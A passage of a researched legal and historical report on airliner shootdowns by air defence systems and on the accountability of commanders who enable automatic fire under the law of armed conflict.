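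Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh publicly accepted full responsibility but kept his post until an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025. In April 2023, an Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces. It sentenced the commander of the launcher to 13 years in prison for firing without authorisation, and the others to between one and three years.

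Many relatives rejected the trial, which they saw as a way to protect more senior officers. In 2021, a Canadian government team had already found no evidence that the attack was planned, but it also blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open and for poor command and control. In a lawsuit that Iran did not contest, an Ontario judge ruled that the attack was probably intentional.

Iran offered $150,000 for each victim of the Ukraine International Airlines flight it shot down. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom wanted Iran to accept fuller responsibility, and took it to the International Court of Justice in 2023. In a separate case, Ontario's appeal court upheld a ruling in August 2025 that the airline had been negligent in letting the flight leave, so the airline could not use the usual limit on compensation.

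### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijani Embraer airliner was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were shooting at Ukrainian drones. Fire from a Pantsir-S1, a short-range system with missiles and guns, damaged the aircraft, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed. Thirty-eight people died and 29 survived.

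The official explanation changed several times:

- Russia's aviation agency first suggested a bird strike, as The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down* recounts.
- Three days after the crash, President Putin apologised that it had happened in Russian airspace and said that air defences had been repelling drones at the time, but did not say that they had hit the aircraft (Fortune (2024) quotes the Kremlin's transcript).
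- In October 2025, he told President Aliyev of Azerbaijan that Russia had fired two missiles while tracking three drones. He cited "some technical malfunction" of the air defence system, according to a transcript on the President of Azerbaijan's website.
- In April 2026, the two governments attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system", in the English text of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). TASS, the Russian state news agency, translated the phrase as an "unintentional strike".

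None of these explanations identifies the person who fired or the officer who gave permission. In July 2025, the Azerbaijani news site Minval published a statement, which it attributed to the Pantsir's commander, that he had fired on orders received by telephone. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the statement is genuine. "Unintended operation" could equally describe an automatic launch or a crew that fired at a drone and hit something else. According to RFE/RL, Putin also suggested that the missiles might have self-destructed a few metres from the aircraft, which would be a fault in the missiles after launch. There is no public evidence that the Pantsir was in automatic mode.

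Putin promised a legal assessment of what all the responsible officials had done. Two months later, Russian investigators closed the criminal case without holding anyone accountable. Azerbaijan had long demanded an admission, compensation and punishment. In the April settlement, it obtained the first two and, in effect, gave up its demand for punishment. The governments did not publish the compensation sums. Russia had earlier pointed to 358.4 million roubles that an insurer had paid to survivors and families, but Azerbaijan objected that insurance was no substitute for compensation from the state. JAMnews mentions reports that some of the military personnel involved were promoted.

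By July 2026, Azerbaijan was preparing to resume direct flights to Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash* (2026).

### Whom the courts and armed forces punished

| Flight | Operators | Unit commander | Senior commanders | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | No one | No one; the Pentagon withdrew a letter of censure to the captain's adviser | No one | The United States paid families without admitting liability |
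| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Not publicly identified | Not publicly identified | Three separatists got life sentences in their absence | International bodies found Russia responsible; Russia rejects this |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752 | Short sentences for some of those involved | 13 years in prison | No known punishment of the force's commander | Iran admitted the shootdown and offered payment; other states are suing it |
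| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | No one publicly known | No one publicly known | No one publicly known | Russia admitted the role of its air defences and agreed to pay compensation |

These few cases suggest that states punish unauthorised fire much more readily than authorised mistakes. The convicted separatists had no legal right to use the missile, and the Iranian commander, according to the court, had fired without permission. The US Navy decided that Rogers had acted within his orders, and nobody punished him. US Central Command likewise disciplined nobody for the F-18 that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. Russia has not published enough about Flight 8243 to show whether the air defence crew followed orders.

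If a commander turns on automatic fire with superiors' permission, and the criteria comply with the rules of engagement, a wrong shot would be an authorised mistake. The American Mind expects such a commander to take responsibility for the consequences. Judging by past cases, the commander would probably face an investigation but no punishment.

The argument for leniency is respectable. Crowe thought captains needed some latitude because they cannot resolve every doubt before an attacker comes within range. The Navy had ended the careers of two officers on USS Stark the year before for failing to prepare for an attack. If it had also punished Rogers for honestly mistaking an airliner for an attacker, captains might have concluded that any decision could end their careers. But a state that excuses a captain for that reason should accept responsibility itself, and the United States took eight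 years to settle with the families.

These four cases also weaken one argument for requiring a person to judge each engagement. Amoroso and Tamburrini value human control partly because a person, unlike a machine, can be held responsible for the result. A person could have been held responsible in all four cases, but only Iran is known to have punished anyone who took part in the firing.

### The moral crumple zone

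In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the public and investigators tend to blame the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which pilots struggled after the autopilot disconnected.

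The theory predicts that operators and junior commanders will suffer most. Flight 752 fits this best, since the launcher's commander received the longest sentence and the head of the force kept his job. The fit is imperfect, though, because the commander had more than nominal control if, as the court found, he fired despite orders to wait.

The other cases do not fit well with the pattern of blaming the missile crew. In the Malaysia Airlines case, the court convicted people outside the launcher's crew, whose members remain unidentified. Russia blamed the loss of Flight 8243 on a malfunction rather than on the air defence crew.

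Elish's theory partly fits the Vincennes case. Time reported that early leaks from Fogarty's investigation blamed "the men who were operating" the machines. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The Navy's explanation therefore protected the technology at the operators' expense. But the Navy also protected the operators. Fogarty attributed their errors to stress and the confusion of battle, his superiors accepted that nobody was culpable, and Crowe shifted the main responsibility to Iran.

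An armed force has reasons to protect its own people from punishment that the owner of a power plant may not have. It will soon ask other crews to make the same decisions, and punishing a captain raises questions about the admiral who agreed with him. Elish's theory may explain who gets blamed in official reports and the press better than it explains who gets punished.

### Responsibility for the software

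In *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that investigators don't look back far enough, because many military accidents originate years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what software should do. The Pentagon has usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build and test the system in that order. The people who will use the system in combat give most of their feedback near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive.

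Ding's best evidence from the Vincennes concerns the display of altitude. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. In the 1970s, he pressed for an indicator that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not include one, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then discussed them with the developers in one meeting of a few hours.

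This casts doubt on Crist's criticism of the captain's adviser. Crist wrote that a quick look at the screen would have shown the altitude increasing. A single look would have shown only a number, not whether it was rising, which made the error easier to commit. But the number was above 12,000 feet, so it should at least have raised doubts if the adviser had heard that the aircraft was diving towards the ship.

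Ding also discusses a possible mix-up of track numbers. When Aegis merged its data with another ship's, it changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number then passed to a distant US Navy aircraft that was landing. Operators who called up the old number might have seen that aircraft descending. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this theory, because one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. But that aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, which does not explain why several people remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty thought one of them was remembering the airliner's height as it fell, half a minute after the missile hit.

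On Patriot, Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who blamed much of what went wrong in 2003 on how the Army bought the system. An earlier failure supports Ding's argument better. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error had grown while the battery's computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Better contact with the crews could have corrected that assumption.

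Ding's cases show that software decisions contributed to accidents, but not how much. Other ships used Aegis without shooting down an airliner, and a crew that was not in a gun battle might have read the same display correctly. His one success is planning software that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and relied on during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That software scheduled flights and did not have to identify targets while under attack.

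His point about accountability is stronger. He counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. Elish's theory fits the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker much better than it fits the Vincennes. Ten sailors died, and the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the developers of its confusing touch-screen steering to account.

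US law also makes it hard to hold contractors liable. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992 because the claims arose from combat. Carlucci ordered changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but the government held no one responsible for their design.

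### If the systems had been in automatic mode

Whether Aegis would have fired at Flight 655 automatically depends on the rule its captain had approved. A rule for low, fast missiles would not have covered an airliner at 12,000 feet. But an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off, so a broad rule covering any aircraft with that label within 20 nautical miles and heading for the ship would have applied. Aegis could then have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did.

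Automatic mode would have left a clearer record of responsibility on the Vincennes, showing that the captain had approved a doctrine statement, when somebody activated it and when somebody made the weapons live. Such a record is useful when investigators cannot tell who made a decision, but in 1988 everyone knew that Captain Rogers had decided to fire, and the Navy cleared him because it judged the decision reasonable. A better record would have changed the result only if the Navy had also asked whether it was reasonable to approve such a broad doctrine statement near a civilian air corridor. Rogers would have found that approval harder to defend than a decision under pressure, because he would have had weeks to think about it.

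In the Iranian case, the court convicted the launcher's commander of firing without permission. Automatic mode might have shifted the blame to his superiors. If a senior officer had ordered him to use it beside an international airport, he could have argued that the order gave him permission in advance. But he would probably still have gone to prison if he had chosen the mode himself.

Flight 8243 shows the opposite danger, that a state could blame the machine for its operators' mistakes. Russia described the shootdown as a malfunction and then as an unintended operation, without publishing evidence that the launcher had fired by itself. With automatic mode on, that explanation would sound more plausible, even if the Pantsir had worked exactly as it was set to. Investigators could distinguish a fault from a bad setting by checking the system's recorded data against the criteria its crew had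 entered. Fogarty could make this kind of check because his own navy delivered the Vincennes tapes to its laboratory within three days. The investigators of Flight 17 never obtained the launcher or its crew from Russia, so even a perfect record inside the launcher would not have helped them.

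## What the law asks of a commander who turns on automatic fire

The law of armed conflict binds a commander who turns on automatic fire, because many of its duties apply to the people who plan an attack or decide to make one. This holds even if the system kills airline passengers whose aircraft the commander never saw on a screen. These duties protect civilians but not friendly pilots, who belong to the armed forces, so the losses of the British Tornado and the US F-18 in 2003 were matters for military discipline.

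### Why a defensive shot counts as an attack

The fullest list of a commander's duties is in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a missile that a ship fires at an enemy aircraft in self-defence is an attack. In 2001 a UN tribunal held, in the case of the Bosnian Croats Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, that it does not matter who fired first (the Case Matrix Network, an online legal library, reproduces the passage). A captain acting in self-defence therefore has the same duties to civilians as one on the offensive.

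What counts as the attack is less clear when a weapon fires by itself. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats an attack as a specific operation, limited in time and place. A doctrine statement that a captain activates for 20 minutes during a raid fits that description well, but one left active for six months hardly does. Each launch then looks like a separate attack, and nobody decides on it at the time. *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, a post from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, warns against relying only on the treaty's short definition. The safest course for a commander is to treat activating the mode as a decision to make every attack that follows, and to keep checking while it is on.

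### Which states the rules bind

Most states are parties to the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran have not ratified it. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) points out that Israel has not either. States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they regard them as binding. The ICRC matches the duties in Article 57, on precautions in attack, to seven customary rules. But a government that never accepted the treaty can more easily dispute the exact wording of a customary rule.

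Article 49 also limits the treaty's rules on attacks to fighting that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths and damage. Article 57 therefore gives full protection to people in a town where debris may fall, but much vaguer protection to passengers in an airliner over the sea. Jean-François Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, leaves naval and air warfare out of his study *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) for this reason, but he thinks customary law certainly requires more detailed precautions there. The detailed steps for attacks on land are the best available guide to what would be reasonable for a ship's captain.

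### Article 57 before any target appears

The duty to take constant care to spare civilians covers all military operations, including movements before combat. A captain who stations a ship under a busy air route with automatic fire on could arguably breach that duty before the ship fires at anything.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A captain who approves a rule for automatic fire has no target to examine yet and can only verify the rule, for example by running recordings of past air traffic through it to see whether any airliners match. Even if none of 3,000 recorded airliner flights matches, the true rate of wrong matches could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, with 30 airliners a day, the risk of a wrong match would be at most about one in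 800 for an hour's activation, but a month's activation could produce almost one wrong match on average.

Quéguiner accepts that targets which appear suddenly require a faster analysis based on predetermined criteria, as long as the procedure leaves room for practical precautions. In Iraq in 2003, US forces usually assessed the danger to civilians fairly well when they planned a strike, but did worse with sudden targets. Quéguiner also says that a commander who attacks on mere suspicion violates the law. This is hard to reconcile with a broad use of weapons free, a status under which a crew's orders allow it to fire at unidentified tracks. The shot is lawful only if other evidence, such as a closed airspace and a missile's speed, shows that the track is military.

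The duty to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm applies to the choice of engagement mode. Quéguiner argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons, but must use those they have when practically possible. By the same reasoning, a captain who has time to use a more selective setting, such as Auto-Special for missiles only, should not choose a less selective one for convenience. The duty can also cover the direction and timing of fire. In 1991, coalition planners advised pilots to attack bridges in Iraqi cities lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would fall in the river. A C-RAM commander can similarly choose firing sectors in which stray shells would land away from houses.

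Article 57 also prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The civilians considered are usually those near the target, such as residents under falling debris. But Quéguiner also counts victims of mistaken identification as incidental casualties, and on that view a captain must weigh the likely number of wrong matches. At the highest rate consistent with the clean test, and with 180 people on each airliner, an hour of automatic fire would kill 0.2 people on average. It is hard to call that excessive while a dozen missiles are approaching a ship with 300 sailors. A month of automatic fire would kill about 160 people on average, which would be very hard to justify without strong signs of an attack.

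### Cancelling an attack that nobody is watching

An attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Quéguiner describes this as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know. In an example from Australia's military manual, an aircrew finds a protective emblem on its target and must suspend the attack. In 1999, a NATO pilot who noticed a church beside a Yugoslav radar steered the bomb he had already released into the woods.

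On an Aegis ship, any operator who recognises a track as an airliner would have the same duty to speak up, and anyone able to turn the key or abort the missile would have to do so. Battle orders should therefore state that a junior sailor can stop automatic fire without first persuading the captain. A crew that leaves the console, as a Patriot crew reportedly did in 2003, cannot carry out this duty.

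The treaty does not say to whom the mistake must become apparent. If the software has data that would reveal an airliner but no person sees that data, the commander can argue that nothing became apparent to anyone. Accepting that argument would make an inattentive crew legally safer than an alert one. A better reading combines this duty with the duty of constant care, so that a commander who creates the danger must also arrange for somebody to notice it.

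Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a person to perform it. Even if they are right, the system has to be able to do the analysis. Phalanx cannot check whose aircraft it is targeting, so people have to determine that before they switch it to automatic.

### What is feasible in advance

Later treaties on particular weapons describe feasible precautions as those practically possible given the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. Lack of time may therefore excuse an operator's mistake at launch without excusing the captain's decision, weeks earlier, to approve the rule.

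Checking air traffic data is the easiest precaution to require. Timetables, flight plans and published routes are available before a ship sails, and most airliners broadcast their positions. The broadcasts can be false, and an enemy can jam them, so a captain should not treat every broadcasting aircraft as harmless or every silent one as hostile. But ignoring data the ship already receives would be hard to defend, because Quéguiner says a force must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it.

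A captain can exclude air routes from automatic fire and keep semi-automatic mode for tracks inside them, so the crew can still stop an attacker who uses one.

Closing the airspace protects passengers better than any firing rule, but a ship's captain can usually only ask for it. Article 58 makes the state partly responsible for this protection, requiring it to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks as far as feasible. A government that puts its missile batteries on alert beside an open airport will struggle to show that it has met this duty, even if every crew follows its orders. Article 57 also requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A notice to pilots is the obvious way to give this warning, but it takes time to work because some aircraft will already be in the air when it comes out.

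Time limits keep the earlier checks valid. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker has to update the information. A captain who tested a rule in port should check it again before activating it and whenever flight schedules change. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes including such limits in the definition of meaningful human control. Commanders would have to understand a weapon, explain its limitations to their forces, restrict at least when and where it operates, and be able to investigate anything unexpected it does.

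### The rules on civil aircraft

Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States added it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The article preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, and another article preserves the freedom of action of states affected by a war. Lawyers therefore disagree about how much the rule adds during an armed conflict. The UN aviation body's council nevertheless applied the convention against Russia over the downing of Flight 17.

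An airliner can become a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Leaving an air corridor or failing to answer a radio call meets neither condition. Article 52 also requires that objects normally used for civilian purposes be presumed civilian if there is doubt. This helps protect an aircraft that the crew knows to be an airliner, but gives less guidance about a symbol on a screen when the crew does not yet know what kind of object it is.

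The *San Remo Manual* (1994), in which a group of lawyers and naval experts restated the law of war at sea, gives the most practical advice, though it is not binding. It recommends procedures that keep warship commanders continuously informed of civil routes and flight plans, and notices that warn pilots of dangerous areas. If a civil aircraft enters such an area anyway, military forces should use every available means to identify and warn it, including its transponder code, its flight plan and a call to air traffic control. A person can take these steps during an engagement if there is time. In automatic mode, the captain has to build the results into the engagement criteria beforehand or exclude aircraft from the automatic engagement rule.

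Medical aircraft have additional protection under the Protocol. A force may notify the enemy of their flights, particularly when they will come within range of missiles. The enemy must then quickly tell its units and instruct them how to recognise the aircraft. Near the front line, a medical aircraft flies at its own risk if the two sides have no agreement covering it, but forces must still respect it once they have recognised it. A system that does not check whether an aircraft is medical cannot recognise one, so the commander has to load the notified flight into the system or suspend automatic fire while the aircraft passes.

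### The commander's own crime

A commander who breaks Article 57 has not necessarily committed a war crime. Liability under international criminal law also depends on the person's part in the crime and what he knew or wanted. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, applies the rules on liability to autonomous weapons and treats the weapon as a tool. Someone who uses one intending to kill civilians commits the crime directly, much as if he had pulled a trigger. A user may also be guilty if he realises that the weapon is attacking civilians, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing.

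The difficult cases involve a commander who did not want to harm civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. A person who does not aim at a result still legally intends it if they know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court has interpreted this strictly and looks for near certainty.

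Recklessness means knowing of a serious, unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. The ICRC's commentary treats it as sufficient for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians under the Protocol. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Coco gives the example of a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but lets it operate independently in a city, where it destroys a school. He concludes that the general could be guilty as a principal if recklessness is enough.

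Negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, is generally not enough for an international court to convict a commander. A commander who never thinks about airliners may therefore be less likely to be convicted than one who considers the danger and accepts it. Coco suggests that states might lower the threshold for AI systems, but that would change existing law.

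### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility seems to offer a way round this problem, because it allows courts to punish a military commander for crimes they "should have known" about. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine from Article 86 of the Protocol to Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test for civilian superiors is stricter, since they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, according to Public.Law's *Rome Statute*.

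Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, makes two objections to applying the doctrine of superior responsibility to autonomous weapons. First, the doctrine requires effective control, which means authority over people. Courts look for the power to issue orders, promote, discipline and investigate. Commanders move, withdraw and limit every kind of weapon without becoming its superior. Second, the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the necessary intent. If Aegis fires at an airliner and no person has acted criminally, there is no crime for which the captain could be responsible as a superior.

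Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would then have duties to test, monitor and correct the systems, and could be guilty if they should have known something was wrong. Developers and procurement officers could also count as commanders, so the doctrine might cover the kind of contractor that escaped blame after the Vincennes disaster. Scharf and Bazzy write mainly about software that recommended targets in Gaza, and accept that it has no intent and that any punishment must fall on people.

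Spadaro describes the present law better. The proposal uses the "should have known" test but drops the requirement of an underlying crime, without which the test does not apply. It also fits the automatic mode of an older air defence system poorly. Fixed if-then rules do not learn or disobey, and the person who chose them is more easily described as their user than their superior. Command responsibility still applies between people. If a captain commits a crime by using automatic fire, an admiral who should have known and did nothing may be responsible for it.

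The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because direct liability covers commanders who use the weapon knowing what it will do, and military law can punish carelessness. In the United States, neglect is enough for dereliction of duty, the charge against two officers of the Stark. Spadaro mentions a wider idea of command accountability that also includes administrative penalties. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive supplies a standard, since its duty to take appropriate care also covers exempt local defences. The weakness of military offences is that a commander's own armed force usually decides whether to bring charges.

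### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is convicted. Quéguiner stresses that the duties to take precautions are binding and that a state that breaches them is responsible under international law. State responsibility suits automatic fire better than criminal law does, because a claimant state does not have to identify who pressed a button or prove criminal intent.

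The duty to verify a target requires proper effort and good faith, but not a correct result, so civilian deaths do not automatically put the state in breach.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A favourable review of an air defence system would show that crews can use it lawfully, but not that the criteria a captain sets for automatic fire near a particular air route are lawful.

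### One captain, three states of knowledge

In a hypothetical armed conflict, a warship's captain keeps a rule active that allows automatic fire at unidentified aircraft that are within 20 nautical miles and heading for the ship. Thirty airliners a day use a nearby route. After two weeks, the ship shoots down an airliner and kills everyone on board.

Suppose first that the captain knew about the traffic. A three-day test with the weapons locked had shown two of 90 airliners matching the rule. At that rate, about nine of the 420 that passed in two weeks would match, so a wrong engagement was practically certain unless the crew stepped in every time. Knowing this comes close to the knowledge that the ICC requires. If the test had instead suggested a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of a match in two weeks would have been about 4 percent. The captain would then have accepted a risk, and a conviction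 would depend on whether recklessness was enough. In both cases the defence would argue that the captain meant to hit attackers and never made civilians the object of the attack.

Suppose the captain did not know about the route, although it was on a chart in the ship's combat centre. This is negligence, which is generally not a war crime. But the captain failed to do everything feasible to verify the rule, and could face a charge of dereliction. If the captain had deliberately avoided looking at the chart, a prosecutor could argue that this showed awareness of the risk.

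Finally, suppose the captain had the airspace closed, excluded the air route, set a low ceiling and activated the rule for only 20 minutes during a missile attack. Operators had live traffic data and authority to stop fire. An airliner that had lost electrical power then descended towards the ship, transmitting nothing and far off its route, and nobody could identify it in time to stop fire. The captain committed no crime and probably broke no rule on precautions. A court would still ask whether the ship could have kept semi-automatic mode for aircraft during the attack.

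The table gives the likely results, which are inferences from the rules above.

| What the captain knew or did | War crime by the captain | Command responsibility of the admiral | Military offence by the captain | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the traffic | Possible if a wrong match was practically certain; disputed if it was only a risk | Possible if the captain committed a crime and the admiral should have known | Very likely | Very likely |
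| Could have known | Generally no | No, because there is no underlying crime | Likely, for neglect | Likely |
| Took every feasible step | No | No | No | Probably not under the law of armed conflict; a claim under aviation law is possible |

### Questions no court has decided

Courts have had little opportunity to settle these points. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice, but the 1996 settlement ended the case before a judgment on the merits. No court appears to have ruled on a commander's decision to enable automatic air defence. The main open questions are:

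- Is the attack the activation of the mode, each launch, or both?
- Do airline passengers over land have the full protection of Article 57 against a missile fired from the ground, or only the "reasonable precautions" that apply in the air?
- Must a person be watching so that a mistake can become apparent, or is it enough that the software could stop?
- How likely may a wrong match be before it becomes unlawful to leave the mode on?
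- If a rule meant for missiles also matches an airliner, has the captain made civilians the object of an attack?
- Would the ICC convict a commander who knew of a small but real risk to airliners and accepted it?
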